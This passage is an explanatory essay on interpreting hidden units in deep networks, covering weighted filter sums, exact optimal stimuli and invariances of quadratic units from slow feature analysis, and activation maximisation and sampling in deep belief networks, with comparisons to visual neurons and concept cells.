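# Measuring Invariances and Visualising Higher-Layer Features in Deep Networks

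## Hidden units, and why those above the first layer were hard to read

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through many small calculations arranged in layers. One unit, or neuron, performs each calculation. A training procedure adjusts the thousands or millions of numbers used in these calculations until the network does well at some task, but it doesn't record what each unit has come to detect. Researchers have to find that out afterwards by experiment.

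Between 2006 and 2013, researchers developed two ways to study what hidden units above the first layer respond to. Activation maximisation computes the input that excites a unit most, and the other method measures which changes to that input leave the response intact. Both grew out of work on images, where people could already tell what first-layer units did by looking at them but could not do the same for units in higher layers.

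### What a unit computes

A unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The number that comes out is its activation. If the input is a picture with pixel values x₁ to xₙ, the activation of unit i in the first layer is

hᵢ = tanh(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ)

The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1. Many networks instead use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which ranges from 0 to 1. A layer is a group of such units side by side, and the next layer takes their activations as its input. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, writes a layer as hᵏ = tanh(bᵏ + Wᵏhᵏ⁻¹), where h⁰ is the input picture and the matrix Wᵏ holds the weights of layer k. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases change during training and stay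 fixed afterwards.

A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, by Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, used patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each first-layer unit has 196 weights, which can be printed as a 14 by 14 picture with light for positive and dark for negative. This picture shows the input that activates the unit most strongly, because among all inputs of the same overall size, the weighted sum is largest when the input is proportional to the weights, and the S-shaped curve never reverses an ordering. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), starts from this fact.

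First-layer weights, viewed as images, tend to look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits and like Gabor filters in networks trained on patches of natural photographs. A Gabor filter is a small set of stripes that fades out from its centre. It is a wave times a bell curve, cos(2πu/λ + φ) · exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²), with u measured across the stripes and v along them. Its weighted sum is large for an edge or bar of a particular orientation, width and position.

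### One layer up

A second-layer unit's weights connect it to first-layer units, which have no particular order, so displaying the weights as an image produces nothing a person can read.

An obvious way to draw a higher-layer unit is to add up the first-layer pictures, each multiplied by its weight. Honglak Lee and colleagues did this in 2008 and found corner detectors in a second layer. Goodfellow and colleagues drew their deeper units the same way, noting that the method treats each unit as a linear function. Erhan and colleagues objected that nobody knows how many first-layer pictures to keep, that keeping only the strongest few can mislead, and that the sum ignores the S-shaped functions between layers.

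A made-up example shows how much the curves can matter. First-layer unit A has the weight picture w, an edge that is bright on the left, and unit B has −w, the same edge bright on the right. Both use the sigmoid with a bias of −4. A second-layer unit adds their outputs, so its weight picture is w − w, which is blank. But the unit outputs about 0.98 for a strong edge of either kind (a weighted sum of 8 or −8 in A, before the bias), and about 0.04 for a flat grey patch. It detects the edge whichever side is bright, even though its weight picture shows no edge.

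Calculus gives a better answer, though only a local one. The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input is a list with one entry per pixel, stating how fast the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. (Training uses a different gradient, with respect to the weights.) For a first-layer unit this gradient always points along w. For a second-layer unit with weights vᵢ, sitting on first-layer units with activations sᵢ and weight pictures wᵢ, the derivation in Erhan and colleagues comes to

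∂h/∂x = Σᵢ vᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) wᵢ

The factor sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) depends on the input picture and is close to zero when first-layer unit i is fully on or fully off, so the gradient changes from one picture to the next. In the example, the gradient points along w when the edge is bright on the left and along −w when it is bright on the right. The formula reduces roughly to Lee's sum of pictures only if no first-layer unit saturates. A higher unit therefore has no single weight picture that holds for every input, but it has a gradient at each input that a search can follow uphill.

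### The networks of 2006 to 2012

Before 2006, researchers generally got decent results from networks with one or two hidden layers and worse results from deeper ones. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues attributed this to training that started from random weights and often got stuck in poor solutions. The remedy was to train one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learns to model raw images. Its weights are then fixed, and its outputs become the training data for the second layer, and so on up the network. Labels, if there are any, are used at the end to fine-tune all the layers together.

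It was less clear why this helped. One idea in Bengio is that the error signal becomes less informative as it travels down from the output, so lower layers do better with a task of their own. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, ran extensive simulations and favoured a different but compatible explanation: the unlabelled stage confines later training to a region whose solutions carry over better to new data. In one of Erhan's experiments, a network trained on 10 million digit images ended with a lower error when the first 2.5 million were used for unlabelled training than when all 10 million had labels.

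The simplest layer to train this way is an autoencoder, a small network that has to reproduce its own input. It computes h = tanh(W₁x + b₁), then a reconstruction x̂ = tanh(W₂h + b₂), and training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. A stacked autoencoder consists of several of these, each trained on the activations of the one below. A layer with at least as many units as inputs could just copy its input. One remedy is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most units inactive most of the time. Another is the denoising autoencoder, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues introduced in 2008. It receives a corrupted picture, for example one with a random subset of pixels set to zero, and has to restore the original, so copying the input is not enough. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), the same group reported that these networks, unlike ordinary autoencoders, learned Gabor-like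 edge detectors from natural images and large stroke detectors from digits.

A restricted Boltzmann machine does a similar job with probabilities. It has a layer of visible units (the pixels) and a layer of hidden units, and every unit is either on or off. Connections run between the layers but not within them. Each setting of the pixels x and hidden units h has an energy, −b′x − c′h − h′Wx, and settings with lower energy are more probable. Because units within a layer do not interact, the probability that hidden unit i is on, given the picture, is sigmoid(cᵢ + Wᵢx), the usual formula for a unit. The usual training rule, contrastive divergence, starts from a real picture, samples the hidden units, samples a new picture from those, and computes the hidden units again. It then strengthens the connections between pixels and hidden units that were on together for the real picture, and weakens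 the connections between those that were on together for the sampled one.

A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, built one for 28 by 28 images of digits, with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. After fine-tuning, it misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits, against 1.5% for the best ordinary networks not handcrafted for the task. It could also generate new digits by sampling back and forth between the top two layers for a while, then passing the result down to the image layer. Stacked autoencoders have no such procedure, so methods of inspecting units that rely on sampling work only on deep belief networks and their relatives.

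Before 2006, deep networks were generally hard to train, but convolutional networks were an exception, and people trained them with five to seven layers. Each unit in a convolutional network connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the network applies the same detector all over the image. Pooling units then combine neighbouring detectors, often by taking the largest activation. In the convolutional deep belief network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, a first-layer detector covers 10 by 10 pixels and a pooling unit combines a 2 by 2 block of detectors. If a pattern moves by one pixel within the block, a different detector fires and the pooled output hardly changes. Pooling therefore builds in tolerance to small shifts, but it is not obvious how to build in tolerance to an object rotating in depth, so designers can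 only hope that the network learns it during training.

### Why accuracy was not enough

The standard way to judge all these networks was to put a classifier on top and count errors. This tests the whole stack, so good upper layers can hide poor lower ones. Bengio describes experiments in which deep networks trained from random weights reached zero training error when the size of the top hidden layer was not limited. When that layer was forced to be small, the same kind of network did badly on both training and test data. The top two layers had probably been fitting the data by themselves, using a scrambled version of the image from the layers below. In an even starker example, convolutional networks with random, untrained weights in their first layers still beat a trained fully connected network.

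A network can reach a respectable error rate even if its lower layers have learned nothing. The error rate also doesn't show which changes in the input a given unit tolerates. A unit might tolerate a shift but not a rotation, for example, and finding this out requires testing the unit itself.

### Cells in the visual system

Neuroscientists had faced the same problem for decades, and network researchers borrowed much of their vocabulary. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene that can influence its response. For a unit in a network, it is the corresponding part of the input image. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, simple cells respond to an edge or bar at one orientation and one exact position, and a Gabor filter describes them well. Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they keep responding when the edge shifts a little. The made-up unit that ignored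 which side was bright is a crude complex cell. Gabor filters were therefore already familiar when they appeared in trained networks. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had shown in 1996 that a sparse code learned from natural images produces filters much like those of simple cells.

Responses are much stranger at the far end of the visual pathway. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes there for medical reasons. The patients first saw about 94 pictures, to find which ones made a neuron fire. In a second session, they saw three to eight different views of each person, animal, building or object in those pictures. One neuron fired at all seven pictures of the actress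 Jennifer Aniston on her own, with about five spikes each time, and was nearly silent for almost all the others in the set of 87. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", which have no visual feature in common.

For each neuron, the researchers measured how well its firing separated pictures of the preferred person from all other pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A neuron that fires at every picture scores 0.5, and so does one that never fires. To pass, a neuron's score had to beat the scores from 99 random groupings of the same pictures. Of 993 recordings (some from single neurons, others from small clusters), 132 showed a response to at least one picture, and 51 of those passed.

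The researchers warned against concluding that the brain keeps one neuron per celebrity. Eight of the 51 neurons responded to two different people or things, and a hundred pictures is a tiny sample of what a person can recognise. In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that such a neuron responds to about 0.54% of all stimuli. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them, and any given session would leave out nearly all of those. The Aniston neuron also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

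The basic finding has held up. In a 2026 sleep study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 86 of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name. Researchers still dispute what the responses mean. Some have proposed that some of these neurons track visual similarity between faces rather than identity. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) reply that the rival study showed each picture only once and used a lenient threshold for counting a response. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but visual similarity does not easily explain a response to a written name.

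### Selectivity and invariance

The Berry neuron is remarkable because it is both selective and invariant. It is selective in that it responds strongly to few inputs and weakly to the rest. Invariant means that it keeps its response when the input changes in some way, here in pose, costume or even medium. A unit is always invariant to particular kinds of change, so one that tolerates shifts may fail completely on rotations.

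It is easy to make a unit invariant or selective if the other property doesn't matter. A unit whose output is stuck at its maximum responds the same way when the picture is rotated, shifted or replaced with a different one. By a naive test it is as invariant as possible, but its output carries no information about the input. A unit that fires only for one exact arrangement of 196 pixel values is as selective as possible, but it will probably never fire again, because cameras don't produce exactly the same picture twice.

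A useful feature detector must be both selective and invariant, which is difficult because loosening a unit so that it accepts a rotated face also makes it more likely to accept things that are not faces. A test therefore has to measure both. Suppose a unit fires for 1 in 100 random pictures and for 30 in 100 slightly rotated copies of its best ones. It fires thirty times as often near its best inputs as it does by chance. A unit that always fires responds to every rotated copy, but also to every random picture, so we learn nothing about it from the rotation. The invariance score that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2009 is based on a comparison of this kind.

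## Optimal stimuli and invariances of quadratic units (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006)

A researcher can read a first-layer unit's best input from its weights, but no general formula gives the best input of a unit deep in a network. Quadratic units, which fall between these two cases, can tolerate changes in a picture, as complex cells do, but are simple enough that a researcher can calculate the best input exactly and list the changes that affect the response least. In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) describe both calculations and apply them to units trained with photographs.

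### What a quadratic unit computes

The output of a quadratic unit is

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

Here x is the list of N pixel values, fᵀx is the usual weighted sum with one weight per pixel, and c is a constant. The quadratic term xᵀHx multiplies every pixel value by itself and by every other pixel value, weights each product by an entry in an N by N table H, and adds the results. If the entry for two pixels is positive, the unit responds more when they are both brighter or both darker than mid-grey.

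A symmetric table like H has N special directions v₁ to v_N, called eigenvectors. Each is itself a picture, of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and H only stretches it: Hvᵢ = μᵢvᵢ. The stretching factors μᵢ are the eigenvalues, in order from largest to smallest. In these terms the unit becomes

g(x) = Σᵢ ½μᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² + fᵀx + c

This is a small two-layer network. Each subunit in the first layer measures how well the input matches one eigenvector, and the output unit sums the squares of these matches, each weighted by ½μᵢ. Squaring removes the sign, so an edge and its photographic negative count the same. Subunits with negative eigenvalues inhibit the output unit.

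The standard model of a complex cell is a special case with two subunits. Both are Gabor filters with the same orientation and stripe width, but the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. As an edge moves, one filter's response weakens while the other's strengthens, and the sum of their squares stays about the same, just as sin² + cos² always equals 1.

Pictures of the subunits alone are not enough to characterise a unit, because many different sets of subunits compute exactly the same function. Rotating the excitatory subunits among themselves, after scaling each by √(μᵢ/2), leaves the sum of squares unchanged. When Berkes and Wiskott randomly rotated the subunits of one trained unit, the new pictures were less structured, although the orientation and stripe width were still visible. The best input is the same for all these networks, since it depends only on g.

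### The best input of a fixed size

If H has any positive eigenvalue, raising the contrast of a suitable image raises the response without limit, so the optimal stimulus is defined only among inputs of a fixed norm r. It is the x that maximises g(x) on the sphere xᵀx = r². Berkes and Wiskott usually set r to the average norm of the training inputs.

The best input looks like f when r is very small, because the linear term dominates, and like v₁ when r is very large. Physiologists sometimes fix the contrast instead of the norm, which can also change the best input. A striped pattern can grow larger without getting fainter at fixed contrast, but not at fixed norm.

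At the highest point on the sphere, the gradient of g has to point straight out from the centre. If it had any sideways part, a small step along the sphere in that direction would raise the response. The gradient is Hx + f and the outward direction is x, so for some number λ, the Lagrange multiplier,

Hx + f = λx, or x = (λI − H)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix. Several values of λ can give a point on the sphere, including the lowest point. To tell them apart, take an x that satisfies the equation and any other point y on the sphere. A few lines of algebra give

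g(y) − g(x) = −½(y − x)ᵀ(λI − H)(y − x)

If λ is at least as large as the top eigenvalue μ₁, the right-hand side is never positive, so no y beats x. The search can therefore ignore every λ below μ₁. Above μ₁, the length of x follows from

‖x‖² = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀf)² / (λ − μᵢ)²

Every term shrinks as λ grows, so the length of x falls steadily and equals r at only one value of λ, which is no larger than μ₁ + ‖f‖/r. This reduces a search over N pixel values to a search over one number in a known interval. Bisection finds that number by repeatedly testing the middle of the interval and keeping the upper half if x is too long or the lower half if x is too short.

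For a unit with two inputs, eigenvalues 4 and 1, r = 1, and an f with a component of 1 along each eigenvector, the interval for λ runs from 4 to about 5.41. Its midpoint, 4.71, gives an x of length 1.44, which is too long, so λ must be larger. The next midpoint, 5.06, gives a length of 0.97, which is slightly too short. Further halving gives λ ≈ 5.03 and a best input of about (0.97, 0.25). This input lies mostly along the first eigenvector, even though the linear term weights both directions equally. The same procedure applied to −g finds the optimal inhibitory stimulus, the input that lowers the response most.

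Specialists in optimisation call this the trust-region subproblem. *An active-set algorithm for norm constrained quadratic problems* (Rontsis, Goulart and Nakatsukasa, 2019) describes efficient ways to solve it for large N. It also describes an exception called the hard case, in which λ equals the extreme eigenvalue (here μ₁). This can only happen if f has no component along v₁. The formula may then give an x that is too short even at λ = μ₁, and adding enough of v₁ brings it to length r. Either sign of v₁ works equally well, so the best input is no longer unique. With no linear term, the best inputs are rv₁ and −rv₁.

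Gradient ascent on the sphere could stop at a local maximum lower than the global one, but a quadratic function has at most one such maximum there. This limit is not guaranteed for units in deep networks.

### Why exact invariance is uninformative

Once the best input is known, an obvious next step is to look for changes that leave the response exactly as it was. At the peak there are none, because the response falls in every direction. (The exception is a unit with f = 0 whose top eigenvalues are equal.)

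Away from the optimal stimuli, a unit has far too many invariances. With N inputs, the input sphere has N − 1 dimensions, and the points on it that give the same response form a surface of N − 2 dimensions, much as a contour line on a hillside joins points of the same height. For a unit with 50 inputs, an ordinary picture lies on a 48-dimensional surface of pictures that all give the same response, and only one direction, the gradient along the sphere, changes the response to first order. This holds for any smooth unit, even one with random weights. Berkes and Wiskott concluded that knowing a unit is invariant to rotation at some picture may be useful, but that the unit is equally invariant there to a huge number of other changes that nobody could name.

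Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, followed such contours in real neurons. They recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys while a search program adjusted computer-generated images until a chosen recording site fired as strongly as possible. They then showed a grid of variations on that image and drew contours through the responses, producing 90 maps in all. One site, late in the visual pathway, responded most strongly to a reddish-pink round object. Along the contour at 80% of the maximum, the object kept roughly the same shape while its colour went all the way round the colour circle. Most contours had no such simple description. Wang and Ponce suspect that nameable changes such as rotation are a small fraction of all the changes that leave a neuron's response unchanged.

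This evidence from a very different system supports Berkes and Wiskott's argument. It also raises a problem for tests that try rotations, shifts and other familiar changes, because people thought of those changes in advance.

### The flattest directions around the peak

Berkes and Wiskott therefore adopted a weaker definition of invariance. Moving away from the peak in any direction lowers the response, but much more slowly in some directions than in others. They define a unit's invariances as the directions in which the response curves downwards least.

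Measuring the curvature takes some care, because a straight step from the peak leaves the sphere and changes the norm. The right path is a great circle, the spherical equivalent of a straight line. From the best input x₊, in a direction w of length 1 at right angles to it, the path is

x(α) = cos(α) x₊ + sin(α) r w

At α = 0 this is the best input, and at 90 degrees nothing of the best input is left, only w at full strength. The second derivative of the response at the peak, per unit of distance along the path, is

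wᵀHw − (x₊ᵀHx₊ + fᵀx₊)/r²

The first term is the curvature of g, and the second comes from the curvature of the sphere. Because Hx₊ + f = λx₊ at the peak, the second term equals λ, so the total curvature is wᵀHw − λ, which is never positive because λ is at least μ₁. The flattest direction is the w that maximises wᵀHw. Restricting H to the directions orthogonal to x₊ and taking the eigenvectors of the resulting smaller matrix gives N − 1 directions, ordered from flattest to steepest.

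To interpret a direction, Berkes and Wiskott moved both ways along the great circle from the best input, measuring the response at each step, and stopped when it dropped below 80% of the maximum or the angle reached 90 degrees. The successive images form a short film of how the input can change while the unit's response stays high.

A unit with three inputs shows how this works. Let f = 0, c = 0 and r = 1, with eigenvalues 4, 4 and 1. If a, b and d are the components of the input along the three eigenvectors, the response is

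g = 2a² + 2b² + ½d²

The first eigenvector, (1, 0, 0), is one of the best inputs, with a response of 2. If the input rotates by an angle α towards the second eigenvector, the response is 2cos²α + 2sin²α, which stays at 2 all the way to 90 degrees, and the curvature is 4 − 4 = 0. If it rotates towards the third instead, the response is 2cos²α + ½sin²α, or 2 − 1.5sin²α, and the curvature is 1 − 4 = −3. The response falls to 1.6, 80% of the maximum, at about 31 degrees (sin²α = 0.267), and to 0.5 at 90 degrees. If the first two eigenvectors were Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart, this unit would be a complex cell whose response is unaffected by small shifts of an edge but has limited tolerance for whatever change the third eigenvector produces.

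This unit is exactly invariant at the peak because the eigenvalues are equal, which is exceptional. If the second eigenvalue were 3.9, the response at 90 degrees would be 1.95, or 97.5% of the maximum. The unit would then have no invariance under the strict definition, although its behaviour would hardly have changed.

The definition is local, and Berkes and Wiskott point out that the longer walk is only for display. Wang and Ponce searched for pictures that gave a unit in an image classifier the same response, starting either from one of the unit's peaks or from random images. In every layer they tested, the random starts led to pictures farther from the peak than the local search could reach. The units had several separate peaks, so an analysis around one of them misses the rest.

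In the same experiment, for units in the classifier's next-to-last layer, the farthest picture at a given response level was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest, in visual difference. The response of these units falls at a similar rate in every direction, so ranking directions by flatness would reveal less about them than about units in middle layers, where the ratio was larger.

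### Units trained on moving pictures

The units for the test came from an earlier project, *Applying Slow Feature Analysis to Image Sequences Yields a Rich Repertoire* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2002). Berkes and Wiskott moved a small window over 36 photographs of natural scenes, shifting, rotating and zooming at the same time. Each simulation used 150,000 frames of 16 by 16 pixels. To keep the computation manageable, they used principal component analysis to reduce the 256 pixel values to 50 numbers, keeping the combinations of pixels that vary most from patch to patch.

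Slow feature analysis then learned the units without labels, based on the idea that objects change slowly while pixels change fast. When a striped shirt moves slightly, many pixels flip between light and dark, but it is still a striped shirt. If a unit's output changes slowly even though it is computed from single frames, it therefore probably reflects something about the scene. If y(t) is a unit's output at time t, the method looks for the function g that minimizes the average of (dy/dt)². The output must have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, which rules out a constant output. Each further unit must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, or they would all learn the same function.

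This problem has an exact solution for quadratic functions. Fifty inputs give 1,325 single values, squares and pairwise products, and every quadratic unit is a weighted sum of these plus a constant. Finding the slowest weighted sum requires two tables, one showing how the 1,325 quantities vary together and one showing how their rates of change vary together. A standard eigenvalue calculation on these tables gives all the units at once, from slowest to fastest, with no risk of getting stuck in a poor solution.

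The first two units tracked average brightness and its square. The optimal stimuli of almost all the other units looked like Gabor filters. Unit 4 is the clearest example. Its two largest eigenvalues are 6.56 and 6.54, and their eigenvectors are two Gabor patterns a quarter-cycle apart. Berkes and Wiskott moved 90 degrees from its optimal stimulus in the direction that changed the response least. This shifted the stripes without turning them, and the response was still 99.6% of the maximum. Moving in another direction rotated the stripes, and the response dropped below 80% at 55 degrees.

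These numbers are close to what the eigenvalues alone predict. Without the linear and constant terms, the response at 90 degrees would be 6.54/6.56 of the maximum, or 99.7%. The next two eigenvalues, 4.72 and 4.64, would bring the response down to 80% at 58 and 56 degrees. (The 55 degrees are a distance along the great circle. They do not mean that the stripes turned by 55 degrees.)

Other units tolerated changes in position, size, stripe width or curvature. Unit 28, by contrast, responded to vertical edges in the lower half of its patch, but vertical edges in the upper half inhibited it, so an edge running through the whole patch produced only a weak response. Physiologists call cells that behave this way end-inhibited.

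In a larger simulation with pairs of successive frames as input, Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, separately tested the first 100 units with a method physiologists use. They showed each unit a moving striped pattern and measured its modulation ratio, which reflects how much the response rises and falls as the stripes pass. Physiologists count a cell as complex if this ratio is below 1, and the highest value among these units was 0.16. Of the 100 units, 98 had both a Gabor-like best input and tolerance to shifts.

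The units' invariances reflect the movements in their training data more than the content of the photographs. When Berkes and Wiskott replaced the photographs with random noise that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail, the resulting units were almost identical. Changing the movements changed the units a great deal. Gabor-like best inputs appeared only if the window shifted, and rotation alone produced circular patterns.

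Later work weakened the case that the brain learns complex cells this way. Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014), in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, trained a related model with pairs of squared filters and examined the complete set of filters instead of only the slowest. Filters trained for slowness on natural films did not settle on small regions of the image, unlike those of real complex cells. The filters became localised when training favoured sparse responses. This counts against slowness as a full account of the visual cortex, but the calculations of best inputs and invariances do not depend on how a unit was trained.

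### Looking at the invariances

The directions are often hard to interpret as images. For one unit, the picture w for a change in curvature had no recognisable structure, but adding some of it to the best input bent the stripes. Berkes and Wiskott used this to criticise two studies from 2003, by Hashimoto and by Bartsch and Obermayer, which displayed the eigenvectors of quadratic units as "relevant features" and discarded some that looked unstructured. Berkes and Wiskott argued that only the eigenvectors with the largest positive and negative eigenvalues should be read as pictures of what a unit prefers or rejects, and only when the linear term is negligible. They thought the other eigenvectors should be applied as changes to the best input.

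Researchers have since returned to reading eigenvectors directly, with some success. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks whose layers multiply two weighted sums instead of passing one through a nonlinear function. Each output is a quadratic function of the layer's input, mostly without a linear term in their experiments. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also very similar across networks trained from different random starts.

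For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors both show the top horizontal stroke, but at different positions. Pearce and colleagues treat them as two detectors. In Berkes and Wiskott's terms, the second would be an invariance of the first, because the score for "5" stays high as the stroke moves. The mathematics is the same under both descriptions, and the accuracy figures show that these few directions account for nearly all of the computation.

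### Which invariances beat chance

Every unit, even one with random weights, has a flattest direction, so ranking a unit's directions by flatness doesn't show that training produced any of its invariances. To judge that, Berkes and Wiskott needed to know how flat the directions of an untrained unit would be.

For comparison, Berkes and Wiskott generated random quadratic functions whose output, like that of the trained units, had an average of zero and a variance of 1 on the training pictures. Without this matching, a random function's output could vary far more or less than a trained unit's, and its curvatures would scale accordingly. To generate the functions, they transformed the input values, their squares and their products to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, then drew a random vector of length 1 in that space. Any such vector corresponds to a quadratic function with the required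 average and variance.

For each random function, Berkes and Wiskott calculated the best input and the curvatures around it, then kept one curvature at random so that the measurements would be independent. They repeated this until they had 50,000 curvatures. They counted a trained unit's invariance as significant if its curvature was closer to zero than the 95% confidence limit from the random functions.

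In the first 50 trained units, 28% of the invariances were significant, or about 14 of the 49 directions per unit on average. The flattest direction, usually a shift of the stripes, was significant in every unit. The number of significant invariances was highest in the slowest units and tended to fall in faster ones.

Berkes and Wiskott also report that 46 of the 50 units had three or more significant invariances, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If 5% of random directions pass the test, a random unit with 49 directions would have two or three significant invariances by chance. The overall rate of 28% is much stronger evidence that training flattened some directions. The test also applies to one direction at a time, and because a unit's eigenvalues depend on each other, the test cannot show that a particular combination of invariances is unusual.

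### When the best input is unusual

Berkes and Wiskott warned that a unit may rarely or never receive anything like its optimal stimulus, the input that produces the highest response. If few natural images resemble that stimulus, other images may drive the unit far more often and describe its role better. One sign of this problem is a response to the optimal stimulus far outside the unit's normal range, which suggests that an artificial image has pushed the unit into an unusual state. They called the description of a unit by its optimal stimulus "at least incomplete", though still extremely informative in practice.

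In Berkes and Wiskott's main experiment, every best input had to be a mixture of the 50 components that vary most in natural patches, so it could not contain much fine pixel noise. In one of their 2005 control experiments, they left out this reduction and used patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Nearly all of the first 100 units still had Gabor-like best inputs, but two had best inputs that looked like checkerboards. These two units responded only to very fine patterns, and fine detail makes up little of the contrast in natural photographs. They probably almost never receive a checkerboard as input, so their best inputs give little idea of which photographs activate them.

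## Activation maximisation in networks trained without labels (Erhan and colleagues, 2009)

The exact calculation for quadratic units does not work for a unit two or three sigmoid layers above the pixels. Erhan and colleagues wanted a picture for any unit in any layer, and they compared three ways of producing one, using the same kinds of network. The first adds up the filters (the weight pictures) of the layer below. The second generates pictures from a deep belief network while holding the unit on. The third, which they called activation maximisation, starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation.

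Later researchers mostly took up activation maximisation. A 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the problem. But Berkes and Wiskott had posed it for quadratic units in 2006, though Erhan and colleagues did not cite them.

### Adding up the filters below

The weighted sum was the established method. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) used it in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* to test whether a second layer learns anything like V2, the cortical area that receives V1's output. (Erhan and colleagues date the paper to 2008, when it appeared in print.) They stacked two restricted Boltzmann machines, the first with 400 units, and trained them on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 14 by 14 pixels. A penalty kept each unit's average activation near a low target, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05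 in the second.

The first-layer units became Gabor-like edge detectors. In the second layer, most weights were very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative, so each unit's picture was in effect the sum of a handful of edges. In some pictures the edges lined up end to end to form a longer contour, and in others two edges met at an angle, as in a corner or a junction.

The sum leaves out the sigmoids, so a unit whose picture shows a corner may not respond to corners. To check, Lee and colleagues measured how units in both layers of their network responded to a set of angles made of two lines. Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu had shown the same angles to macaque monkeys while recording from V2 neurons. In the examples Lee and colleagues plotted, each unit responded most when the two lines matched its strongest edges. Of the second-layer units, 17% responded most to an angle between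 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the monkey neurons and 2% of the units in a network trained without the sparsity penalty.

So the weighted sum was a fairly good guide in this network, probably because so few weights mattered. The comparison with the brain is looser, since Lee and colleagues first removed the units that did not respond strongly to corners and edges. They also warned that the match does not mean the cortex is a restricted Boltzmann machine. Corners and contours may be basic to the statistics of natural images, in which case quite different learning systems would also find them.

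The corners also depend on the sparsity target, which the researcher chooses. When Hu, Qi and Zhang drew the second layer of a sparse deep belief network in the same way in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm*, a target of 0.02 gave pictures that looked like the first layer's edges, and a target of 0.04 gave corners.

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, extended the method to a third layer. They drew each third-layer detector as a sum of second-layer pictures, which were sums of first-layer filters. They trained the first layer on natural scenes, then trained two more layers on up to 100 photographs from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs, without marking where the object was. The 40 second-layer pictures showed parts of objects, and the 24 third-layer pictures showed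 larger arrangements of those parts.

To support their visualisations with measurements, Lee and colleagues trained separate networks on faces, motorbikes and cars. They measured how well each detector's activation alone distinguished its network's category from the other two, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if the detector ranks every picture of its category above all the others.

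| Network trained on | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Motorbikes | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These scores are calculated from the detectors' responses, so they do not depend on whether the weighted sum depicts a detector accurately. But the increase from the first layer to the second is partly due to the training data, since the first layer learned from general scenes and the second only from the category in question. The increase from the second layer to the third is harder to attribute to the training data, because both layers learned from the same photographs. Lee and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Its second layer learned some parts specific to one category and some shared by several, and its third layer was again more specific.

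### Sampling with one unit held on

Hinton and colleagues had found a way to choose which digit their deep belief network generates. According to the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, the network has ten label units alongside the 500 units just below the top layer, and they hold the chosen digit's label fixed during sampling.

To inspect hidden unit i of layer j, Erhan and colleagues ignored everything above layer j and fixed the unit at 1. They then alternated between sampling layer j − 1 given layer j and sampling the rest of layer j given layer j − 1. Every 100 rounds, they passed the current state of layer j − 1 down through the network to produce an image. Each image is a sample from p(x | hᵢ = 1), the network's distribution over inputs given that the unit is on. Researchers can view several samples side by side or average them.

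The method is attractive because the only choice is how many samples to draw. In practice, however, the alternating chain sometimes stays near one kind of picture and rarely reaches the others, so a row of samples can look more uniform than the distribution is.

### Searching for the best input

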